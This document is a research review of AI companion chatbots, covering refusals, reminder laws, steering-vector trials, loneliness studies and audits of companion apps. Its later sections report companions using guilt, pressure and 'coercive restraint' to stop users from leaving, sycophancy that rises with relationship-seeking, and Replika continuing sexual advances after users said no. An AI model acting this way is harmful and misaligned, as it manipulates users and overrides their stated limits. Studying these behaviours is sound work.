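One man came to think of ChatGPT as a friend after reading newspaper articles and hearing about other people's wonderful conversations with it. When it refused to discuss something, he was angry and sad and said, "I felt like I was losing a friend". Another interviewee thought of the chatbot as a tool but still felt "kind of betrayed" when it would not help in an online argument. Apparently, people can feel let down by a refusal without being attached to the system if they expected it to take their side.

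A third user had been chatting about how alcohol tired him more as he got older. The chatbot told him it could not give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. This clumsy refusal made him feel that the chatbot was no longer on his side. It also made him trust the people behind it less, and he began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared.

These accounts give some support to Ni and Yang's untested idea of Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm. But the distress did not always last. The man who had felt he was losing a friend later decided that ChatGPT had been right to tell him to seek help, and he wished he had listened earlier. He said he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre. The interviewee who had felt betrayed eventually saw the refusal as a machine trying to be safe, but "still felt like nobody could help me".

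The survey results were similar. Participants read examples of refusals and rated their likely effects from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 (slightly harmful) for the short term and 4.07 (about neutral) for the long term. Participants were predicting the effects on other people, though, and most of the examples came from news stories and Reddit discussions, where bad experiences are more common.

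#### Who gets the blame

The interviewees cared less about the literal meaning of a refusal than about whether it implied they had done something wrong. The woman who disliked soft refusals had felt ashamed the first time a chatbot told her it couldn't talk about something. She preferred a line she had seen from Replika, "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic," which puts the fault on the system instead of the user. However, if the company has forbidden the topic, the line is untrue, and the user may wait for the companion to finish learning. Another interviewee suggested a kinder message that could also be accurate, in which the chatbot says that it is an AI, can make mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt her.

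Current models often do the opposite. Li and colleagues sorted refusals by the reason given: the model's lack of ability, its maker's rules, or the harm or wrongness of the request. Most of the 16 models mainly cited harm or wrongness, which puts the responsibility on the user. They tended to compensate by offering safer alternatives but did little to soften the refusal itself. A moral judgement may be appropriate for many of the harmful requests in that test, but it would be much less appropriate when someone asks her companion for a painful but innocent kind of reassurance.

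Blaming the company's rules for a refusal also has drawbacks. One of Tang's interviewees said that hard refusals sounded "corporate" and different from the voice she was used to. The ChatGPT users in Lee's interviews resented safety replies that seemed to come from OpenAI. A refusal can name the rule honestly in the companion's usual manner, but none of these studies tested this with people attached to a companion.

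#### Before and after a refusal

Users and professionals wanted chatbots to explain their limits before people confided in them. One clinician compared this to telling new patients that she must act if she thinks they are going to kill themselves. Another wanted something like a medicine label, including signs that the chatbot might be starting to do harm. Users also asked for a chance to clarify what they meant before the chatbot refused, which might have helped the man who was only talking about getting older.

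Professionals were more concerned about what happens afterwards. One described clients who felt she had broken their trust by reporting that they were suicidal, and who said they would never tell her anything again. A therapist can often repair that relationship over the following weeks, but she doubted that a chatbot could. Another suggested that a chatbot could check whether the user had called any of the services it recommended, since people do not like to disappoint someone they have a meaningful relationship with. That might get more people to call, but it would also use the bond to pressure them, which is what critics of companion design object to.

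Tang and colleagues conclude that a refusal should be judged together with the rest of the system. They argue that the same words affect people differently when a chatbot has explained its limits and kept a suitable distance than when it has encouraged intimacy and then withdraws. Their interviews make this plausible, but the researchers did not compare the two kinds of system. They also left out romantic and sexual role play, so the study provides little evidence about the kind of boundary that Luka imposed.

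### Laws on reminders and crisis referrals

Some laws now dictate part of what a companion says. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services and to report on how they use their protocols for these cases. Tang and colleagues worry that such rules encourage standard messages that protect companies legally but ignore the user's situation. One of their interviewees was afraid to call 988, the American crisis line, because it might send the police to her home. The professionals knew that a referral can feel like abandonment but generally thought that leaving a crisis to a chatbot was more dangerous. One suggested letting users choose whether to call or text a crisis service, since even a small choice can remind people that they have some control.

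Higley (2026) reports in *Ask the expert* that New York requires companion platforms to remind users at least every three hours that the companion is not human and "is unable to feel human emotion". California's law is similar but focuses more narrowly on minors.

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counts 16 states that had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and ten of the new laws include specific provisions for minors. States focused on minors partly because a White House order discouraged them from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for protecting children. The report finds documented emotional harm among adults as well.

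It also argues that lawmakers should not treat companion apps as a separate category, because any chatbot that can hold an emotional conversation carries similar risks. Shi and colleagues agree that rules for companion apps alone would miss most of the people who get emotional support from AI. They propose a different kind of disclosure, in which every AI platform would tell users before the first conversation that they may come to use the system for emotional support, and that this could gradually make them less inclined to turn to other people.

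### Do reminders work?

The reminder laws are based on the idea that people will become less dependent on a chatbot if they keep in mind that it isn't human. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study technology and health, dispute this in an opinion paper from February 2026, which the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summarises in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. The two researchers think reminders may be useless for people who deliberately seek out a chatbot for conversation, and could make some of them more attached or more distressed.

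Their best-supported point is that users already know they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion, 98% of participants whose chatbot had no AI label correctly said afterwards that it was an AI, compared with 99% of those who had seen a label. Almost 30% of the people without a label remembered seeing one. These participants were not companion users, but attached users of Replika and ChatGPT can also know that they are not talking to a person. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* calls this mixture of knowledge and feeling "dual consciousness".

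A reminder might still do some good by bringing what users already know to the front of their minds, as when someone points out that it is 2 a.m. to a person who knows the time. But because users already have this knowledge, reminders are less likely to have a large effect.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo go further and suggest that reminders could strengthen attachment. People often confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, so a reminder that it isn't human might encourage them to reveal more, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. A survey of 2,400 people in Shibuya's *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) offers some support. Those who saw AI as distinctly non-human and also felt that its replies matched their own way of thinking had about 11 times the odds of having confided in it, compared with the baseline group. But the survey measured both perceptions at one point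 in time, so it cannot show that seeing AI as non-human made anyone open up.

There is also evidence against this part of their argument. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes a small experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot introduced as human, even when they knew it was not. If that result holds up, reminders could make people confide less. Reminders might deepen attachment, but that idea depends on several links that nobody has tested together.

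The argument that reminders can cause distress is more convincing. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo refer to a "bittersweet paradox" in which people get support from a chatbot and are also sad that it isn't human. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) quotes a companion user who was sad to be "venting to an AI because it feels like I have no one else". This user had that thought without a reminder, and a message every three hours could bring it back at a bad moment, such as during a conversation about loneliness.

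Their most serious concern is that someone might want to die in order to join a companion they can't reach in this world. They mention a young person who died by suicide and expressed this wish in a final message. The message is a good reason to be careful about wording, especially in a crisis, but it does not show that a reminder contributed to the death. Campos-Castillo also told Higley that outside stress and mental health problems might explain both heavy chatbot use and the desire to escape to another reality.

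#### A test with strangers

The closest thing to a test of reminders is *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), which used a language model to write 2,240 short conversations between a user and a chatbot. In some, the chatbot mentioned that it was an AI whenever this was relevant. In others, it showed sympathy, claimed to have feelings or called the user "my darling". A control group of conversations had no special behaviour. In the first of two studies, 628 American adults each read 15 conversations and rated the chatbot.

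The AI disclaimers made the chatbot less likeable and lowered "cognitive trust", the willingness to rely on it for information and help with tasks. Anthis and colleagues do not report a similar drop in "affective trust", the willingness to be vulnerable with it. Lawmakers want nearly the opposite, because they intend reminders to loosen an emotional bond without making good advice less credible. However, the study was not designed to compare individual behaviours precisely, so it could have missed a modest effect on affective trust.

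Readers disliked excessive intimacy as well as chatbots that said "I am an AI". Chatbots that claimed a relationship with the user scored lower on likeability, humanlikeness and both kinds of trust, and a second study with 3,646 people in four countries confirmed this. But the readers were judging someone else's conversation, and the same endearment might sound very different to a person who has talked with a companion every night for a year.

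No published study seems to have tested New York's required reminders on people with an established companion, so it is unknown whether they reduce dependence, hurt lonely users or are simply ignored. A useful trial would randomly assign new and long-standing users to get reminders every three hours, only on the first day or not at all, and then track their attachment, loneliness and use for several months. New users might accept "I'm an AI" as part of the companion's character, while long-standing users might hear it as a sudden change.

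#### What a reminder could usefully say

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of ways to reduce the risks of humanlike chatbots, suggests a short explanation before regular use and occasional reminders in which the chatbot breaks character. It warns that disclosure alone may not be enough, because people can respond to a chatbot as if it were human even when they know it isn't.

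Disclosures may have more effect when they tell people something new. In the persuasion experiment, a second group read before chatting that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and this made it less persuasive. Most companion users already know they are talking to software, but they may not know that their conversations lack the legal confidentiality of therapy, which Campos-Castillo lists among her concerns, or that the company can alter the companion at any time. Telling them might reduce their trust in the company, but any remaining trust would be better founded.

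Laestadius wants researchers to find out when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them to protect users' mental health. A fixed three-hour timer goes off whatever the user is discussing, so it might interrupt a harmless word game or a user's account of her mother's death. A better rule might require companies to explain fully at the start that the companion is an AI and allow some flexibility about later reminders, as long as the companion always answers truthfully when asked whether it is human.

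## Weeks of use with warmer and more reserved models

People's reactions to one reply may be a poor guide to how they feel about a chatbot after a month of daily conversations. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied the longer period in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomly assigning British adults a chatbot that either acted as if it wanted a relationship with them or kept its distance. Their trial is the best evidence so far on how a chatbot's manner affects attachment, but it is weaker evidence about boundaries because the chatbots that kept their distance were also cold.

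### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

A relationship-seeking model presents itself as personal and invested in a bond with the user. In this trial, the model joked, expressed simulated emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and gradually revealed more about itself.

Kirk and colleagues produced such behaviour by changing the model's internal activity, because users can get a model to depart from written instructions. They simulated users who demanded a different style halfway through a conversation, for example by asking the model to talk like a close friend. Models with only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

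A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer a long list of numbers represents the text so far. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to the first. Kirk and colleagues added theirs at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, after multiplying it by a chosen strength, λ:

new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

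When λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. When λ is 1, the researchers add the full vector, and the model becomes strongly relationship-seeking. When λ is −1, they subtract it, and the model becomes formal and distant.

To find the vector, the researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant reply to the same message. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and distant ones less likely, while subtracting it did the opposite. They left the rest of the model unchanged. Steered models barely changed their style when simulated users demanded a different one. In a separate study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, and about equally coherent throughout.

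The vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The main trial used λ values between −1 and 1, but its warmer models were probably also more agreeable, which could explain some of their appeal.

### Four weeks with five versions of a model

The main trial enrolled 2,028 adults who resembled the UK population in age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to conversations about either emotional topics or government policy, and to a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Participants chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly divide people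 between the two studies, so comparisons between one session and a month of use are less reliable than comparisons between models.

Most results compare the average for the two positive strengths with the average for the two negative ones.

| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Relationship-seeking models compared with reserved models |
|---|---|
| Engaging | 7.4 points higher |
| Likeable | 5.4 points higher |
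| Helpful | No clear difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 points higher |
| Feeling understood and connected | 10.3 points higher |
| Wanting to discuss problems with the AI, or acting on its advice | 2.7 points higher |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 points higher |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 points higher |
| Seeing the AI as more of a friend than a tool | 14.5 points higher |

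The gap in engagement narrowed considerably over the month, which the average doesn't show. After the first conversation, people rated relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than reserved ones, but after the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the reserved models rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the narrowing came from people warming to the reserved models. People's first impressions of a reserved chatbot are apparently a poor guide to what they will think of it a month later.

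Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a relationship-seeking strength of about 0.5. At full strength, the model may have put people off with too much emotion or too many claims about its life. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a strength of about 0.28, fairly close to the strength that produced the most attachment.

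At the end of the month, participants learned that the servers would shut down. They could leave at once or spend extra unpaid time saying goodbye. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more sadness about the conversations ending than those who left. The month-long participants had about twice the odds of saying goodbye as people who had only one session.

People were not clearly more likely to say goodbye to relationship-seeking models than to reserved ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest model. But 16% of those who did felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 4% of those who said goodbye to models at the other strengths. A formal reply to a farewell may have felt like a snub. This is one of the few signs in the trial that a distant chatbot can hurt people who have never used a warmer one.

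### Liking and wanting

Research on addiction distinguishes "liking", the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from "wanting", the urge to have it again. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other. For example, someone may keep opening a phone game long after it has stopped being fun.

Kirk and colleagues think people in their trial also came to want relationship-seeking models more while liking them less. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the model, and wanting by how sad people were that the week's conversations were over. Over the month, people found relationship-seeking models less engaging but became sadder about the conversations ending. People also felt less understood over time, and this decline was faster with relationship-seeking models. The excitement of a new human friendship fades too, but friends usually come to understand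 each other better.

Over the month, liking and wanting both rose in 45% of participants and both fell in 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted the model more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues consider a possible sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a reserved one, one more person will show this pattern. When they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model to policy conversations with a reserved one, the estimate was one more for every 11 people.

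These figures are not rates of addiction, because the researchers sorted people by the direction of their trends, and someone whose feelings hardly changed could still fall into the worrying group. They also measured wanting with a single question about sadness. Scores rose mainly in the last week, when participants in every group were about to lose the model, and people can be sad to lose something they enjoy without being dependent on it. The increased interest in future companionship is better evidence of wanting. It appeared after a month with a relationship-seeking model but not after a single session.

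The month of conversations had little effect on people's emotional or social health. The average difference in emotional health between relationship-seeking and reserved models was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These narrow intervals rule out more than a small average benefit or harm over four weeks, but a few people could still have been badly affected, and effects could take longer to appear.

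People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations), but no worse than people who had only one session. The difference may reflect a small benefit from discussing policy rather than harm from discussing emotional topics.

### How long relief from loneliness lasts

Kirk and colleagues' results seem to conflict with experiments in which companions made people less lonely. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 34 to 27 after talking to the chatbot and from 38 to 31 after talking to a person. It fell by 3 points after YouTube and rose by 5 after doing nothing. The groups in the main analysis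 were small because about half of the recruits failed a comprehension check, but the results held when the researchers included them.

In a longer experiment, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. Their loneliness fell by an average of about 6 points during each conversation. But people who only answered the daily questions about loneliness also became less lonely over the week. In his 2026 review, De Freitas describes the relief as acute rather than durable, because it returned with each conversation but did not build up. This largely resolves the conflict, since De Freitas and his colleagues measured loneliness right after a conversation, while Kirk and colleagues measured it before and after a month. Kirk's participants also felt a little better right after talking to a relationship-seeking model, but that benefit shrank over the weeks.

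Other trials lasting two or three weeks also found no lasting relief. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, Replika had no overall effect on people's loneliness, social health or relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their social lives, but the study did not randomly assign that perception. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and wanting company could also have made them more inclined to notice changes in their relationships.

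UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 new university students. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, another talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Sam improved people's mood more than the journal did but was no better than the journal at reducing loneliness. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, notes that students have many chances to meet people, so AI companions might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

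Most people in the trials had not sought out a chatbot companion, and those who do may need one more. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 student Replika users, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% of similar students. Thirty of them said, without being asked directly, that Replika had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey doesn't establish what would have happened without Replika, but an average effect of zero among trial volunteers doesn't prove that these students were wrong.

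### Limits without coldness

De Freitas and colleagues' fifth study comes closest to separating the effects of a chatbot's manner from those of its limits. They randomly assigned 1,381 people to talk for 15 minutes to one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4. One was a caring companion called Jessie. The second was an unemotional assistant that could help with any topic. The third was also unemotional, but it could only convert units, do basic arithmetic and correct grammar, and it declined all other requests.

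| Chatbot | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Feeling heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring companion | 36.3 | 27.5 | 70.6 |
| Unemotional assistant | 35.8 | 33.7 | 24.9 |
| Unemotional chatbot with severe limits | 36.6 | 37.1 | 11.5 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and the assistant by only 2.1, although people could talk to either about anything. A third chatbot, which was also unemotional but had severe limits, did 2.6 points worse than the assistant. These results are weak evidence that coldness does more harm than refusals, because the assistant gave people so little relief that adding limits could hardly reduce it further. The assistant's messages also carried a label saying that an AI system had generated them, and the companion's did not, so manner was not the only difference between the two. The third chatbot's limits were also far stricter than those of any real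 companion. It would only convert miles to kilometres, so it could not help someone who wanted to talk about her day.

Neither the experiment nor Kirk and colleagues' trial included a caring companion that declines some requests. When Kirk and colleagues checked their steering vector, they combined ratings of the model's warmth, sensitivity and sociability with ratings of how humanlike it was and how much it seemed like a friend. They treated these as one quality and varied them together. No setting of λ was designed to produce a companion that is affectionate but firm about being an AI, and the reserved models were not designed to refuse more requests.

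The trial provides some indirect evidence about boundaries that are present from the start. Each participant's model kept the same manner throughout, and people gradually came to like the reserved models more. This suggests that users can get used to a reserved model when it has not replaced a warmer one. However, the researchers paid participants to keep coming back, whereas an ordinary user who disliked a formal chatbot could have switched to a warmer one.

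No published trial seems to have varied a companion's boundaries while keeping its warmth constant, or to have measured how trust develops over weeks with a companion whose boundaries stay consistent.

The closest evidence on trust comes from *GROW* (2026), a study of an AI coach that helped students with their goals and well-being. The students' trust depended less on warm replies than on whether the coach remembered their goals and followed up on them. Students who lost trust in the coach called it robotic, shallow or inattentive, but did not complain that it cared too little. Trust also seemed to depend on whether the coach's role and limits were clear. This supports the idea that people can trust a chatbot with clear boundaries. But the study did not compare this coach with one whose boundaries were vague, and students may want different things from a coach than from a friend.

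Anthis and colleagues found that readers had less affective and cognitive trust in chatbots that invalidated the user, whereas AI disclaimers clearly reduced only cognitive trust. People may therefore react differently to a dismissive chatbot than to one that plainly states it is an AI.

A direct test would have to measure trust and attachment separately, because a user might miss her companion while doubting what it tells her. *Generative Confidants* (2026) warns that attachment can look like emotional trust, which researchers have rarely studied in people who get support from AI.

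Researchers may not need a company's cooperation to run such a test. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their views of it began to resemble their views of their own companions. The study had no comparison group, so the change may partly reflect people settling into their usual answers. Still, the result suggests researchers could build a warm companion, give it firm limits for some users but not others, and learn something about established relationships within a couple of months.

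### Does heavy use cause dependence?

Kirk and colleagues' trial is good evidence that a model's manner can increase signs of attachment. It is harder to show that using a chatbot a lot makes people dependent or lonely, because lonely people may use chatbots more.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

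In the best-known result, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but they did not randomly assign how long people chatted. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone lonelier and also led them to spend more time with ChatGPT. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but every participant used a chatbot, so the drop could have had other causes, such as the season.

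Even the results about voices are less solid than they look. After adjustment for time spent chatting, people with the engaging voice were less dependent than people with text, which seems to contradict Kirk's finding that warmer models increase attachment. However, the engaging voice itself led people to chat longer, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. Comparing people who chatted for six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical users of the engaging voice with text users who were keener than most of their group, which could make the voice look safer than it is.

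People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it. This fits the critics' worry that people trust agreeable companions too much, but dependence could also make people more trusting.

Most participants used the chatbot lightly and were not very dependent on it, so the averages may hide what happens to heavy users. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), analysed more than three million conversations and found that a small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. Some evidence also suggests that companions are not addictive for everyone. According to De Freitas's review, word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial. But the trial's participants had not chosen Replika for themselves, unlike its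 most devoted users.

#### Following users for a year

Studies of people who chose their own companions last longer but are more prone to selection bias. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Unlike surveys of current users, the follow-up included 108 people who had stopped using the app.

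Those who had used Character.AI most intensively at first tended to be heavy users a year later. They also used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. Sustained use went with lower well-being, mainly because heavy users spent less time with people in person. The link is small, though. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with a decrease of 0.17 in time spent with people, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 of well-being:

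−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

By this estimate, reduced contact with people accounts for a difference in well-being of only about 2% of a standard deviation, even when chatbot use differs greatly.

Zhang and colleagues interpret this as displacement, in which time with an AI companion replaces time with people. But they measured later use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they cannot tell which changed first. A woman who moves to a new city might see fewer people, feel worse and then turn to a chatbot for company, in which case the chatbot did not cause her isolation. Use at the start of the study did not directly predict later well-being once the researchers accounted for later use.

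Another researcher, Folk, found that chatbot use and loneliness each tend to predict the other. He told 404 Media that this suggests a feedback loop, but cautioned against calling it a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could increase both. He compared chatbots to "social junk food", which is enjoyable at the time but may be less nourishing than human company.

#### Replika users on Reddit

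In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to deal with selection by matching Replika users with people on Reddit who had seemed about equally likely to become Replika users. The comparison groups were people who used general chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who used voice assistants, and people who didn't post about AI assistants. The researchers then compared how each group's language changed from the year before a user's first post or comment on a Replika forum to the year after.

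Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* covers nearly 2,000 Replika users. They began to write more about relationships and grief than the comparison groups, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. The researchers attribute these changes to using a companion, but caution that the findings do not settle whether relying on one is good or bad for people.

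Yuan and colleagues identified users from posts written between January 2023 and February 2025. Replika removed erotic role play during this period, which probably prompted some upset users to post for the first time. The increase in grief could therefore partly reflect losing a companion rather than having one. A first post also doesn't reliably show when someone started using Replika, since people can use an app for months before discussing it online.

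Matching cannot fully account for sudden changes in people's lives, either. Many of the 18 companion users the team interviewed had turned to a companion when they were lonely, after a death or when a relationship broke down. Two people may look alike for a year until one is widowed and downloads Replika. Her posts would probably become sadder whether or not Replika helped. The interviewees did describe relying too much on a companion and withdrawing from people, but some had also practised difficult conversations with one before having them in real life.

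#### Signs of overreliance

*From Reliance to Overreliance* distinguishes how people rely on a companion from the harm that may follow. It defines overreliance to include emotional reliance that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens a user's own judgement. Being unable to make an important decision without a companion might count as overreliance, but asking it for comfort after a bad day would not necessarily count.

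The researchers examined 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding fictional role play. At least one behaviour associated with overreliance appeared in 63% of the conversations, but in only about 10% of the users' messages. Visible harm to users or their relationships appeared in 10.5% of the conversations, so most conversations with a sign of overreliance showed no visible harm.

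That is only partly reassuring, because someone who stops seeing her friends may never mention it to her companion. Many of the transcripts were also very short. Half of the users whose chats had usable dates donated a history covering no more than a few hours. Harm that does appear in a conversation may have been caused by something other than the companion. Users also chose whether to donate their chats, so the percentages may not apply to companion users in general.

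Most of the evidence on teenagers comes from their online posts. Namvarpour and colleagues found posts describing companions as a source of comfort and a way to explore identity or practice relationships. Other posts described emotional dependence, less time with friends and trouble at school. Some teenagers felt guilt or obligation toward their companion even though they knew it was artificial.

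These posts cannot show how common dependence is among teenagers, because the researchers searched for words about attachment, distress and overuse, and set their software to prioritise passages about dependence and difficulty stopping. Teenagers who use a companion occasionally and don't give it much thought would rarely appear in the sample. The trials covered here all recruited adults or university students, so it is unknown whether a month with a warmer model would affect a 14-year-old more than it affected the adults in Kirk's trial.

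## Companions that ignore the user's own boundaries

Users also set limits for their companions, such as by typing "stop" during a flirtatious scene, choosing a "friend" setting instead of a romantic one, or saying goodbye. Companions sometimes ignore these limits. This can keep people talking, but the extra time is a poor sign of trust because many people spend it trying to leave.

### Replies to a goodbye

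Companies that make companion apps have a commercial reason to delay a user's departure, and a goodbye shows when the user is about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports how often users say goodbye, based on a search of chat logs for 60 common farewells. At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Longer conversations were more likely to include a farewell, so users who say goodbye tend to be more engaged.

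The researchers then tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o make small talk as a user for four exchanges, then sent a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and judged which were emotionally manipulative. The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish produced none. The average without Flourish was 37%, which De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette was "much, much larger" than his team had expected.

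| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Asks questions that demand an answer | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will get by staying | 16% |
| Coercive restraint | Says or acts out that the user may not leave | 13% |
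| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

These tactics vary greatly in severity. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" at a party. Coercive restraint would be alarming from anyone, but it appeared in only about 5% of all replies from the five apps.

The audit also doesn't show that companies planned these replies. On Character.AI, for example, users write the characters and intend some of them to be possessive. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from developers' instructions or emerges from training. Flourish shows that a companion can let users leave, though it is a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation and differs from the other apps in many ways.

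### Staying longer without enjoying it

To test whether the tactics work, the team had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 Americans read one of these lines, or a neutral reply, from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The team had preregistered both experiments, publishing its analysis plans in advance.

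| Reply to the goodbye | Extra messages | Extra seconds | Intention to quit the app (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out ("before you go, I want to say one more thing") | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Coercive restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("You're just going to leave?") | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit ("You're leaving already?") | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
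| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than an ordinary farewell did. The Harvard Gazette reported an increase of "up to 14-fold", which refers to the most effective tactic. That figure is so large partly because people who got an ordinary farewell sent almost no further messages. The difference in time was less than a minute and a half.

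Participants also rated how they felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after Jessie hinted at having more to say. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after all five tactics, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry replies were short. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effects.

A third preregistered experiment, with 1,160 people, gives firmer evidence about enjoyment. People who got Jessie's hint were 15 to 18 points more curious on a 100-point scale than people who got an ordinary farewell, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more. The hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so its effect does not seem to depend on a bond with Jessie.

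The extra engagement often consisted of people repeating that they wanted to leave. They did so in 75% of the 250 conversations the researchers read, all of which had continued after a manipulative reply from Jessie, and in 43% they were polite about it. Some people offered to come back later, even after Jessie grabbed their arm. Others were harsher, including one who wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol" after Jessie begged them to stay.

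Grabbing the user's arm raised people's intention to quit by 28 points, begging raised it by 24, and pressure to respond raised it by about 15. A company that counted only messages or minutes would miss this and conclude that grabbing the user's arm was a success. The hint held people longest, and although they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, it did not clearly make them more likely to quit or to criticise the app to others.

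The participants in these experiments were strangers to Jessie and had little reason to feel guilty about leaving. Long-term users may have more reason to, so a plea that annoyed people after 15 minutes might be much more effective after a year. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who described the "guilt and shame" of abandoning a companion by deleting their account or letting it sit idle.

### Sexual advances after "no"

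Some companions have also ignored users who told them to stop. *AI-induced sexual harassment*, the study of Replika reviews mentioned earlier, started with 154,315 reviews from Google's app store, written between 2017 and 2023. The researchers used software to find likely complaints of sexual harassment among the negative reviews, then checked each by hand and kept 800.

In 177 of these reviews (22%), the reviewer described sexual behaviour that continued, often after they had objected. Some had said "no" several times. One told the companion they were already in a relationship, and it replied with a threat to tie them up.

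Another 85 reviews (11%) described controls that failed. Users marked messages as bad, typed "stop" or changed the relationship setting, but the advances continued. One user had chosen the "brother" setting to prevent flirting. Another had paid for a romantic partner but still felt that its sexual role play was an assault.

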